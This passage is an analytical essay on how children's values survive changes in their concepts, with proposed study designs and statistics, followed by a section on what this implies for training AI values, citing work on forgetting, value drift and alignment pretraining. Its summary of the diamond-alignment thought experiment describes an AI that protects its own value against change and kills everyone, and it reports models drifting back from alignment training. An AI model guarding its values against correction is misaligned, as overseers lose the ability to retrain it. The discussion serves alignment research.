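The later value could also have begun before the earlier one ended. Petersen describes evidence that suckling and feeding in rats depend on unrelated mechanisms, and that feeding begins while the rats still suckle. Because both supply food, suckling seems to turn into feeding at weaning. Likewise, a child's pity for lost little persons might fade while a separate fascination with animals, which began at four, comes to motivate the rescuing instead. Her score would never dip, even though the pity had not lasted.

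### Changing the concept and the teaching

Researchers can compare seven-year-olds who have the new concept with seven-year-olds who don't, which removes differences due to age. In the dip example, though, only children who had acquired the concept in the last three months would score low, so the researchers would still need to know when each child acquired it.

Children who learn biology early also tend to differ in other ways, such as having more books or parents who garden. According to Petersen, Kagan and his colleagues found that attentive babies had higher IQ scores just before adolescence, as if one ability had lasted while its outward signs changed. The connection disappeared when the researchers controlled for the families' socioeconomic status.

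Teaching the concept early to a random half of the children avoids this problem, as in the study that taught preschoolers gender constancy. The taught children would also change concepts at nearly the same time, so a 60-point dip would be obvious even in a small study. However, a few lessons may teach children to give the right answers without replacing the concept they think with. And if their parents can restore the value within days, relearning will look just like persistence.

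The researchers therefore need to vary the teaching of the value as well. They could give half the children biology lessons and the other half lessons about something unrelated. Within each half, some children would hear the usual talk about being kind to worms, and others would hear none for a while.

If the value persists unaided, all four groups should keep caring. If reminders maintain it, both groups without the talk should gradually lose it, whatever their lessons were about. If children relearn it after the change, only those who had biology lessons should lose it, and of those, only the ones who still hear the talk should get it back. Studies of adoptees and early tastes rely on the loss of a source but not on a change of concept, while the gender study did the reverse.

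This design can't remove influences inside the child. An inborn softness towards small creatures might restore Nora's care after the change even if nobody mentioned worms again, and the result would look like persistence. To deal with this, researchers could strengthen the early value in randomly chosen children before the concept changes.

Suppose children are randomly assigned to a nursery programme on looking after small animals, and it raises their average score at five from 60 to 75. At ten, after the change, they average 66, while the other children still average 60. Because assignment was random, the two groups should be equally soft-hearted and have similar parents, so the 6-point difference must come from the programme. This suggests that 40% of the care it added has lasted, or 6 of the original 15 points. If the children had lost the value and learned it again because of their temperaments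 or families, both groups should average 60.

If scores have a typical standard deviation of 20, a study would need about 175 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting those 6 points. The programme might also have effects other than a stored value. Some parents may have bought a wormery and kept talking about it, and some children may just have got used to slime. The researchers would have to measure both.

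### New cases and second lessons

The coral and the robot from the timed test would also be useful with children. Suppose a boy protects anything alive and thinks that whatever moves by itself is alive. He then learns that coral is alive and that a robot is not, but nobody has ever told him to care about coral.

If he has carried his value over to the new concept, he should start to care about coral within days and lose interest in the robot. If he lost the value when his concept changed, he should care about neither until he learns it again. If he still uses the old concept, he should go on protecting the robot, at least when he has to answer quickly.

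The timing is essential because a year later, a boy who had relearned a general care for living things would care about coral too, and the test would no longer distinguish persistence from relearning. The researchers should also give the lesson to children who never cared much about living things, in case coral appeals to all children.

When a child has plainly stopped caring about animals, researchers can look for savings (faster relearning), as they did with the Korean adoptees. They could offer weekly stories and visits and count how many a child needs before she gives up some of her playtime to help an animal.

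They should also teach all the children a second value that none of them has held before, such as care for old buildings, as a control like the Japanese sounds in the adoptee research. Suppose the former worm-lovers need six lessons to care about worms and nine to care about old buildings, while the other children need ten for each. The former worm-lovers need four fewer lessons on worms, but one lesson of that difference probably reflects a general readiness to be persuaded. The other three suggest that they kept something specific to worms, or at least to small creatures. That could still be a tolerance for slime, so it would be useful to teach care for another slimy animal as well.

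### What the four explanations predict

The table gives the predictions for pure cases. "Usual teaching" means that family and school go on as before. In the row on new cases, the child has just learned that coral is alive and robots are not.

| Design | Persistence | Maintenance | Relearning | Coexistence | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow each child through the change, with usual teaching | Steady | Steady | Dip, then recovery | Steady | All but relearning |
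| Compare children of the same age with and without the new concept | No difference | No difference | Lower just after the change | No difference | All but relearning |
| Teach the concept early to a random half, with usual teaching | No difference | No difference | Taught half dips, then recovers | No difference | All but relearning |
| Pause teaching and reminders, then teach the concept | Value stays | Value fades, even without the concept lesson | Value falls after the concept lesson and stays low | Value stays | Persistence and coexistence |
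| Strengthen the value at random before the change | Extra care lasts | Extra care lasts only with reminders | Extra care disappears | Extra care lasts | Persistence and coexistence |
| Show new cases just after the change | Coral matters | Coral matters | Neither matters yet | The robot matters | Persistence and maintenance |
| After a lapse, compare learning speed with first-time learners | Faster, if the value was only out of use | Faster, if some of it is left | No faster | No lapse to test | Persistence and maintenance |
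| Ask whether stronger care before the change predicts stronger care after it | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a common source | Yes | All four |

The last row describes the most common kind of study, which is the least useful here. No single design in the table separates all four explanations, but two of them together would. Pausing the teaching separates maintenance and relearning from the other two explanations, and testing children on new cases separates persistence from coexistence. Strengthening the value in randomly chosen children is still necessary to rule out the possibility that a child's temperament produced the value again.

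Children will rarely fit one column. If 40% of the added care survives the change, part of the value has persisted, but a significance test alone would not show this. Some children may also keep the value while others relearn it, so averages cannot replace individual records.

### Whether the score means the same thing

All these designs compare a child's score before the change with her score afterwards. The comparison works only if the score means the same thing at both ages, which psychologists call measurement invariance. A common way to state it is to write a child's answer to one question as

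answer = τ + λ × value + error

Here λ is how strongly the answer depends on her value, and τ is the answer we would expect from a child whose value is zero. If λ and τ are the same at both ages, a higher answer means a stronger value, apart from error. If either has changed, her answer can change while her value stays the same.

Conceptual change is almost certain to alter some of these numbers. Suppose a questionnaire asks whether it is wrong to hurt each of ten living things, six animals and four plants. A girl who thinks that only animals are alive, and cares about everything alive, says yes for the six animals. After she learns that plants are alive, she says yes for all ten. Her score has risen by two-thirds, although she cares about living things as much as before. If she had also come to care half as much, she might have said yes for only five, and the researchers would have seen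 almost no change.

If researchers ask at least two questions at each age, they can test for invariance by checking whether the answers depend on the value in the same way at each age. Petersen says that researchers generally recommend that at least some of the λs and τs match before anyone compares levels across ages, and that relatively few studies establish that they do.

Passing the test isn't enough to show persistence, either. Petersen describes research on arithmetic in which the response times of second-graders and college students passed, even though the children were counting and the students were remembering the answers. Questions about worms might also pass, even if children first answered out of pity and later out of good manners.

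Asking identical questions at every age may make things worse. *Studying Development of Psychopathology Using Changing Measures to Account for Heterotypic Continuity* (Petersen, Demko and colleagues, 2025) followed 231 children between the ages of three and seven and a half and compared three ways of choosing questions about behaviour problems: keeping only the questions that suit every age, asking all the questions at every age, or asking each question only at the ages where it makes sense. A question about biting other children, for example, is more informative about a three-year-old than about a teenager.

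The third method requires putting different questionnaires on one scale. Petersen and colleagues did this by using the questions the questionnaires shared as anchors. If a shared question works the same way at two ages, children's answers to it show how scores on one questionnaire correspond to scores on the other. The remaining questions can then add information at each age.

Petersen and colleagues checked the scores against observers' ratings of how well the children complied with instructions and paid attention. Changing the questions with age raised the correlations by .07 to .13 over the other two methods, and the common scale raised them by .03 to .17 over simple averages. They call these gains modest.

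A study of values could use the method, but conceptual change might alter the anchors. "Is it wrong to hurt living things?" would be a poor anchor because children's concept of a living thing changes. "Would you give up your break to help this frog?" would be better, since a frog counts as alive under both the old concept and the new one, although children also stop seeing the frog as a little person. *Authentic Assessment of Social–Emotional Development in Early Childhood*, a review covering children from birth to eight, finds that researchers still poorly understand how to build measures that fit such changes and still track a child over time.

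### When last year's score seems to cause this year's

Researchers who cannot run an experiment often measure two things at every visit and ask whether one affects the other later. For example, they might ask whether understanding biology at seven changes how much a child cares about worms at eight. The traditional tool is the cross-lagged panel model, which includes an equation such as

care now = a × earlier care + b × earlier understanding + chance

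and a similar one for understanding. If b is positive, researchers may conclude that understanding makes children care more.

*A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) showed that the model can give wrong results when people differ in lasting ways. Suppose some families talk about nature constantly and others never do. This lasting difference accounts for half the variance in care and half the variance in understanding, and chance on the day accounts for the rest. Suppose also that understanding has no effect on care. Any two of the scores then correlate .50, whether they come from the same visit or different ones, and the best-fitting values of a and b are both .33, which wrongly implies that understanding affects care.

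Hamaker and colleagues proposed a model that gives each child her own lasting level, called a random intercept. The coefficient b then measures whether a child who understands more than is usual *for her* in one year cares more than is usual for her in the next. In the example, these yearly departures from her lasting level are pure chance, so b is correctly zero.

Not everyone accepts the new model as the default. Orth, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Testing prospective effects in longitudinal research*, found that the new model fitted real data better but the traditional model gave more consistent effects. They recommend the traditional model for questions about differences between people and the new one for changes within a person. Hamaker (2023) reports in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* that defenders of the traditional model say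 many psychological theories concern longer-lasting differences.

In *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, Lucas (2023) responds that such defences overlook the model's known limitations. In his simulations, the model was very likely to show effects that did not exist, and it sometimes underestimated real ones. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* is a reply to Lucas.

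Lucas seems right on this point, because a researcher who wants to know whether a lasting difference matters still has to avoid mistaking it for an effect of understanding. But the new model can also mislead. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (2026) points out that it assumes a child's lasting level is unrelated to her yearly ups and downs. However, a child who cares a great deal may well respond differently to a good lesson. *Using triangulation to evaluate findings from random-intercept cross-lagged panel models* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2025) reanalysed data from 400 people. The new model had suggested that curiosity and creativity strengthen each other, but other models of the same data contradicted this.

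Choosing between these models doesn't solve the main problem in studying a childhood value. If Nora stored her care at five and the study begins at six, the stored value becomes part of her lasting level, along with the effects of her genes and her father's conversation. The new model treats that whole level as background, so it can't show how much of it comes from the stored value. The plateaus that Fraley and Roberts modelled don't separate these sources either.

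### What researchers may not take away

In the most informative design, researchers would pause the teaching of a value to find out whether a child still needs to be taught it, but it would be unethical to do this with kindness or honesty. If she does still need the teaching, she may be unkind to other children, who never agreed to take part, and nobody could promise to restore what she had lost. Her parents' permission would not remove these objections, and a five-year-old can't give informed consent.

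Adding teaching is easier to justify. In the nursery programme, no child gets less than she would have had otherwise, and the researchers can offer the programme to the comparison group after the study. However, they learn only what happens to the extra care, not to the care the children had already learned at home. Teaching true biology a year early also seems harmless, but the researchers should not teach the comparison group anything false.

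To study withdrawal, researchers would have to rely mainly on events they did not cause, such as a school's nature teacher retiring or a family moving from a house with a garden to a ninth-floor flat. Such events are rarely random, and a move can change much else in a child's life. A researcher who had already been visiting the children for a year would at least know how much they had cared about nature beforehand.

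Researchers could also invent a value that nobody needs. Children could play a game in which they look after glowing shapes that seem to be small animals, and later discover that the shapes are the seeds of one large plant. This would let the researchers control every lesson and reminder, choose the day of the discovery, and stop the teaching without depriving anyone of anything important. But children who have looked after shapes for a month may stop caring about them more easily than Nora would stop caring about worms after rescuing them for four years.

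## What the difference implies for AI systems

Anyone who trains an AI system to value something has to decide when to stop teaching it. If people keep their childhood values when their concepts change, an AI system might also keep its early values without further training. If people instead relearn them, the training may have to continue as long as the system's understanding of the world keeps changing.

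Suppose a company trains a gardening robot not to hurt worms. The robot is controlled by a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes these weights a little at a time. At first, the network represents a worm as anything thin, pink and wriggling, and the robot earns a reward whenever it steers round one. Later, the network learns much more about gardens and comes to represent worms as a kind of animal that need not be pink or moving.

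### What each history would require

If children's values persist, at least one kind of learner can carry a value over from old concepts to new ones. The robot might be able to do this too, though it may lack whatever mechanism children use. If it can, the company could switch off the reward once the early value was strong. But persistence would also preserve early mistakes, so a robot that had learned to protect anything damp would keep doing so.

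If children relearn their values, the values continue only because their source does. Nora's father has to be there when she is sixteen, and he still has to like worms. Similarly, a robot that relearns its values needs a reward that is still on and still accurate. If the company has switched the reward off while the network goes on learning about gardens, the robot will lose the value, because nothing will teach it to spare worms under its new idea of them. The reward may also have become faulty. If it depends on a camera that detects only pink worms, it will teach the robot that only pink worms matter, even though the network now represents some worms as grey.

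If children's values need maintenance, occasional training might be enough to preserve an AI system's values, just as one shock a week was enough to preserve fear in rats that had already learned it. The company would have to find out how rarely, and when, it could repeat the training.

If old concepts coexist with new ones, the robot's choices depend on whether its network keeps the old representation and still uses it. Nora still needs her concept of a somebody for her friends, but the robot may have no other use for "thin, pink and wriggling", and later training could overwrite it. If the old representation survives and still controls steering, the robot may avoid rubber fishing bait and run over a grey worm.

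If people relearn their values, alignment researchers who hope to copy how those values last would have to copy whatever keeps teaching them.

### Diamonds, needs and drives

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner relies on early values lasting. In his thought experiment about training, an AI learns to care about diamonds while it is still fairly stupid. It becomes very intelligent and still cares about them, but it also kills everyone. Turner chose diamonds because they are simpler than human values.

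The AI first acquires a concept of a diamond by learning to predict a large body of data, and it also learns to imitate people. Its trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds. They also swap in other objects and penalise it for approaching those, so that it doesn't learn to like shiny things in general. The tasks become harder, from walking across a room to solving mazes and winning at chess, but each ends beside a diamond. Turner argues that the diamond concept persists because it keeps leading to reward, which leaves little reward to strengthen any stranger concept that might have replaced it. Eventually the AI is clever enough to see that there would be fewer diamonds if it stopped caring about them, so it protects that value.

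For most of this story, the AI receives a reward strong enough to have taught it the value, so we couldn't tell whether the value had persisted or the reward had taught it again at every stage. Only the ending, in which the AI protects its value, clearly describes a value that persists without being taught again. Turner lists a catastrophic change of concepts among his open questions. For example, an AI that believes it is a robot might discover that it runs on a server farm, and it is unclear what being "near" a diamond would then mean to it.

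Critics replied that an AI whose training is all about diamonds never learns to think well. If the trainers give it problems that require thought, the reward will also encourage other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The AI may also learn to like glitter, cut stones or being close to diamonds. When it reflects on these desires, it may not side with the strongest one. Similarly, someone may greatly enjoy mocking her opponents and feel only slightly uneasy about it, but on reflection side with the unease. An early value could therefore persist through the change of concepts and still be overridden by values that the AI acquired along the way.

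Others have suggested that people can work out many of their values again from more basic needs. American law once gave landowners control of the air above their land, however high. After aeroplanes came into use, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. On this account, people revised the concept of ownership by asking what they wanted it for. This is relearning from a common source inside the person. An AI with no basic needs of its own would have nothing to relearn its values from.

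On the same account, people can come to value some things for their own sake. Parents praise a child for sharing her toys, and she keeps sharing long after the praise stops. But such values may always depend on more basic needs. An athlete may think of sport as part of who she is and still build a different life after an injury. If so, changing concepts should do little harm as long as it doesn't change the basic needs.

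Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thinks innate drives keep training people's values. If he is right, Nora's value may seem to last by itself only because nobody can remove the drives that keep training it. A programmer, though, can switch off a network's reward.

### Forgotten, or out of reach

Experiments on networks also let researchers copy a network exactly, stop the lessons for one copy and examine what happens inside it. Researchers have long known that a network trained on a new task may do much worse at an old one, which they call catastrophic forgetting. As with Nora at eleven, the old ability may be gone or only out of use.

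In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), networks learned to sort one set of pictures and then another. In one of three network designs, accuracy on the first set fell from 87% to 48%. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes only the network's internal activity as input. For two of the designs, the probe was only about 1% less accurate than the network had been before learning the second set. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) similarly measures forgetting as the drop in a probe's accuracy from before the new task to after it.

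Like the reminders in the rat experiments, a probe needs an untrained comparison. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a probe scored 45% on a category of pictures that the network had never seen in training. Only a score above this baseline suggests a trace of earlier learning. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) also cites van de Ven and colleagues' warning that a successful probe doesn't by itself show that meaningful knowledge of the task remains. The information may be there without the network using it, like the mouse memories that only a laser could bring out.

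Networks can also lose part of what they learned and keep the rest. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) found that a simple correction to a network's internal features restored most of its performance on an old picture task, but the recovery was incomplete with all but one of the training methods.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a clearer test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They taught a language model six details, such as birthday and employer, about each of 100,000 invented people, and then trained it to answer questions about them. Next, they taught it about another 20,000 invented people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

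To test whether the facts were gone, the researchers retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the first group and tested them on the other half. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Copies taken early in the second task scored nearly 100% after retraining, and those taken at the end scored 96%. Like the shock that revived a rat's fear of a light, the retraining restored information that it did not contain.

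However, the model's concepts barely changed. The concept of a birthday, for example, stayed the same, and the second task used the same kinds of question as the first. Zheng and colleagues also raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44% by freezing the network's lowest layers during later training. Freezing them protects old learning by preventing some of the changes in representation that a test of persistence would need.

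### A memory that comes back by itself

A network can even recover forgotten facts without being trained on them again. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a network on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. The answers for each group came from a separate list, so people in A might live in one set of cities and people in B in another. They then trained it only on new people whose answers came from B's list. Its recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as this training continued, and then slowly declined. The later training included no one from group A, so the recovered facts must have survived the collapse.

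Palit and colleagues explain this with a much simpler network. Each fact has a key, which stands for the question, and the keys are partly alike because the questions are:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

Here μ is the part that all keys share, eᵢ is the part specific to fact i, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys share. When the network learns n new facts, the part of the error common to those facts affects its internal state for every fact, old or new, with weight α. The error on a single new fact affects the state for that fact with a weight of only 1/n. With α = .5 and 1,000 new facts, these weights are .5 and .001.

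The network therefore learns very quickly that answers now come from B's list, which pushes its states for all the old facts in the same direction. It then answers questions about people in group A from the wrong list. Even at the lowest point, though, the simple network ranks the right answer first among the answers on A's list for most of these people.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that keeps the size of each internal state the same. Because the size is fixed, a large shift common to all the states shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with correct answers, so further training reduces it. The old facts then become readable again, except where separate changes have damaged them.

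To check this, the researchers subtracted the common change from the larger network's outputs, and the collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on facts it could already recall. Its recall collapsed and then recovered when it trained on invented people, but never recovered when it trained on real products and their makers. Even so, removing one main direction of change from each set of weights restored its recall of most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

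These results also matter for the studies of children proposed earlier, in which a dip followed by recovery would suggest relearning. In the network, memories that were retained but temporarily inaccessible produced the same pattern. The concepts changed little because the old representations shifted together, roughly keeping their positions relative to one another.

### Behaviour first, representations later

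In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the representations themselves eventually decayed. The researchers trained a network on sequences from an invented four-level grammar, in which each symbol could expand into any of six equivalent pairs. They then continued training it on sequences that used only three of the six. At first, about half of the expansions in the sequences the network generated were ones the researchers had dropped, but this share soon fell to almost zero.

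For a long time afterwards, the network's internal states were still nearly the same whether a dropped pair or one of the others appeared. It could also still use a dropped pair to predict what came next, much as people can understand a word they have stopped using. The representations decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two losses seem to have different causes. Let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. After t steps, a consistent push has moved a weight by an amount proportional to ηt. Random noise has moved it by only about η√t, because many of the steps cancel out. The number of steps needed to move a given distance d is therefore proportional to

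d/η for a consistent push, and (d/η)² for noise.

If the learning rate is 10 times lower, the first kind of change takes 10 times as long and the second takes 100 times as long. Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates covering a tenfold range. The loss of behaviour followed the first pattern and the loss of representations followed the second. They could also delay or prevent the loss of representations by pulling the weights back towards their original values.

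The same thing happened in a network that learned English and French and then trained only on English. It stopped producing French well before 100 training steps, but its ability to represent French sentences declined only after about 100. The network recovered French immediately if French training resumed before that point, but was much worse at relearning it afterward. The Korean adoptees fall between these two cases, since they relearned Korean consonants faster than other people but not immediately.

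If values behave this way, a test soon after the reward stops could overestimate how long the value will last, because it might still fade much later. But no new grammar replaced the old one in this experiment, so the network was more like Nora slowly forgetting what a worm is than Nora learning biology.

### Values through later training

The networks described so far learned facts or grammars, not values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked something closer to values in four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 language models, with three to eight billion weights, during post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. At intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration. Another model, GPT-4o, classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

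The models' stances changed quickly during supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitate example answers. In a Llama model trained on real conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by .38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. The next stage, in which the models learned to prefer some answers to others, usually changed their stances much less when it used two standard datasets. Some of these changes were still noticeable. For example, one method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by .27.

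This is only weak evidence of persistence. In those datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values, so the second stage rarely pushed the models away from what they had learned in the first. When Bhatia and colleagues used pairs of answers with opposite stances, direct preference optimization (DPO) raised support for immigration by .53 if the preferred answers were supportive.

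Another method, PPO, still changed the models' stance very little. But PPO penalises a model for departing from a stored earlier version of itself, so it keeps teaching the old stance throughout training. It is as if Nora's grandmother remembered everything Nora believed at five and corrected her every day. Neither stage aimed to replace the models' concept of immigration, and the study measured only their answers.

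An early state can also outlast the effects of later training, even when developers want those effects to last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that models tend to return towards what they learned in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. They compare each body of training text to a spring that is stiffer the more text there is, so later training disturbs what a model learned from a small amount of text more than what it learned from a large amount. The tendency to return was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. This finding is about what the models write, which could change without any change in their concepts.

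Some researchers therefore start teaching values during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared a model whose early text included extra discussion of well-behaved AI with one pretrained on ordinary text. The first scored 9% on a measure of misalignment and the second 34%. Both had identical post-training, so the 25-point difference must come from the early text. This resembles the design in which researchers strengthen a value in some children before their concepts change.

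However, this result may not show that the model stored a value. Another model had read extra discussion of *badly* behaved AI, and after post-training it too was less misaligned than the ordinary one. If it had stored a value from that reading, it should have been more misaligned. The paper suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. That would be a change in what the model could easily learn, like the change in the girl who got used to slime.

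*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested models' values after further training on 60,000 samples about chemistry. All the models then scored lower on values, but those taught the values from the start kept their lead. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 samples from the original safety training, the models recovered most of what they had lost.

This looks like maintenance, with one reminder for every 20 new samples. It could also be relearning, unless 3,000 samples are too few to teach the values to a model that never had them. The rat experiment checked for relearning by giving the same weekly shocks to untrained rats.

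In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), networks learned conduct from people and then trained in a setting that rewarded only finishing the task. By the end, networks that kept replaying all their earlier experience broke the constraint they had learned in about 12% of cases, compared with at least 99.9% for networks without replay. The people had stopped teaching, but the replaying networks still had a record of their lessons. Whether their conduct persisted depends on whether that record counts as part of the learner, like the metal box that Martin and Deutscher imagined. The new setting changed which actions earned a reward, and such a change does not necessarily alter any concepts.

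Developers can also train a model on texts about values between pretraining and post-training, a stage called midtraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether the effects last. In some studies they lasted through later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, but in another they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason at length. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) discusses compassion for animals, the value closest to Nora's, and the concern that later training might erase it. Later training probably changes many of a model's representations, but a test of behaviour can't show whether it changed the model's concept of an animal.

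### The missing experiment

To find out whether a value can survive a change of concepts without a teacher, researchers would have to train the value, stop rewarding it, force the network to represent the world differently, and then test whether the value remains. No published study seems to have done all of this. Luo and colleagues continued training until the old representations decayed, but their networks had no value whose survival could be tested. *Alignment by Socialization* removed the human lessons but did not force a change of concepts.

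The gardening robot could be the subject of a simulated experiment. In the first garden, every creature is pink and wriggles, and nothing else is pink or wriggles. The robot earns a reward for steering round creatures, even when this makes it late. The researchers then switch off the reward, copy the robot's network and move some copies to a second garden, where they learn only to predict what will happen next. There, some of the pink wriggling things are clockwork toys, and some living creatures are grey and keep still. Living things heal and breed but toys don't, so a network that relies on colour and movement to tell them apart will make bad predictions.

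Other copies should spend just as long making predictions in the first garden, because extra training might weaken the value even if no concept changed. The researchers also need networks that never earned the reward but otherwise had the same training.

Before testing the value, researchers would have to check that the concept had changed. A probe should find the category of living things more easily in copies of the network that shifted to the new concept than in copies that kept the old one. Altering the old representation of pink wriggling things should also no longer affect the network's predictions about what is alive. If it does, the network may have gained the new concept without losing the old one.

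Finally, the researchers would freeze the weights, so that the robot couldn't learn from the test, and see what it steered around. Since the move, some copies would have had a few rewards for sparing pink living worms, as reminders. These worms count as creatures under both concepts. Other copies would have had the full reward for sparing anything alive. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

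| Reward since the move | Persistence | Maintenance | Relearning | Coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Spares grey animals | Spares neither | Spares neither | Spares toys |
| A few reminders | Spares grey animals | Spares grey animals | Spares neither | Spares toys |
| Full reward | Spares grey animals | Spares grey animals | Spares grey animals | Spares grey animals eventually |

Networks that never earned the early reward correspond to the untrained rats, and should spare neither in the first two rows. The result might also be partial, in which case the researchers would compare the trained copies' advantage over untrained ones before and after the change, as with the nursery programme.

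A robot that spares nothing may only have lost access to its value, like the model that could still recall 96% of its facts after retraining. The researchers could give trained and untrained copies a few lessons with pink worms and see which copies start to spare grey animals sooner. They should also test a successful copy again after much more prediction training, in case the value fades as slowly as the dropped grammar did.

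The experiment would be harder to run on a large language model. Nora cared about worms before she knew any biology. A large model's pretraining text probably includes both stories about lonely worms and textbooks about their nerve cords, so the model may learn the two ideas of a worm together, and most of its training in values usually comes later. A small network could learn in the same order as Nora, but it might be a poor guide to the much larger systems that companies build.
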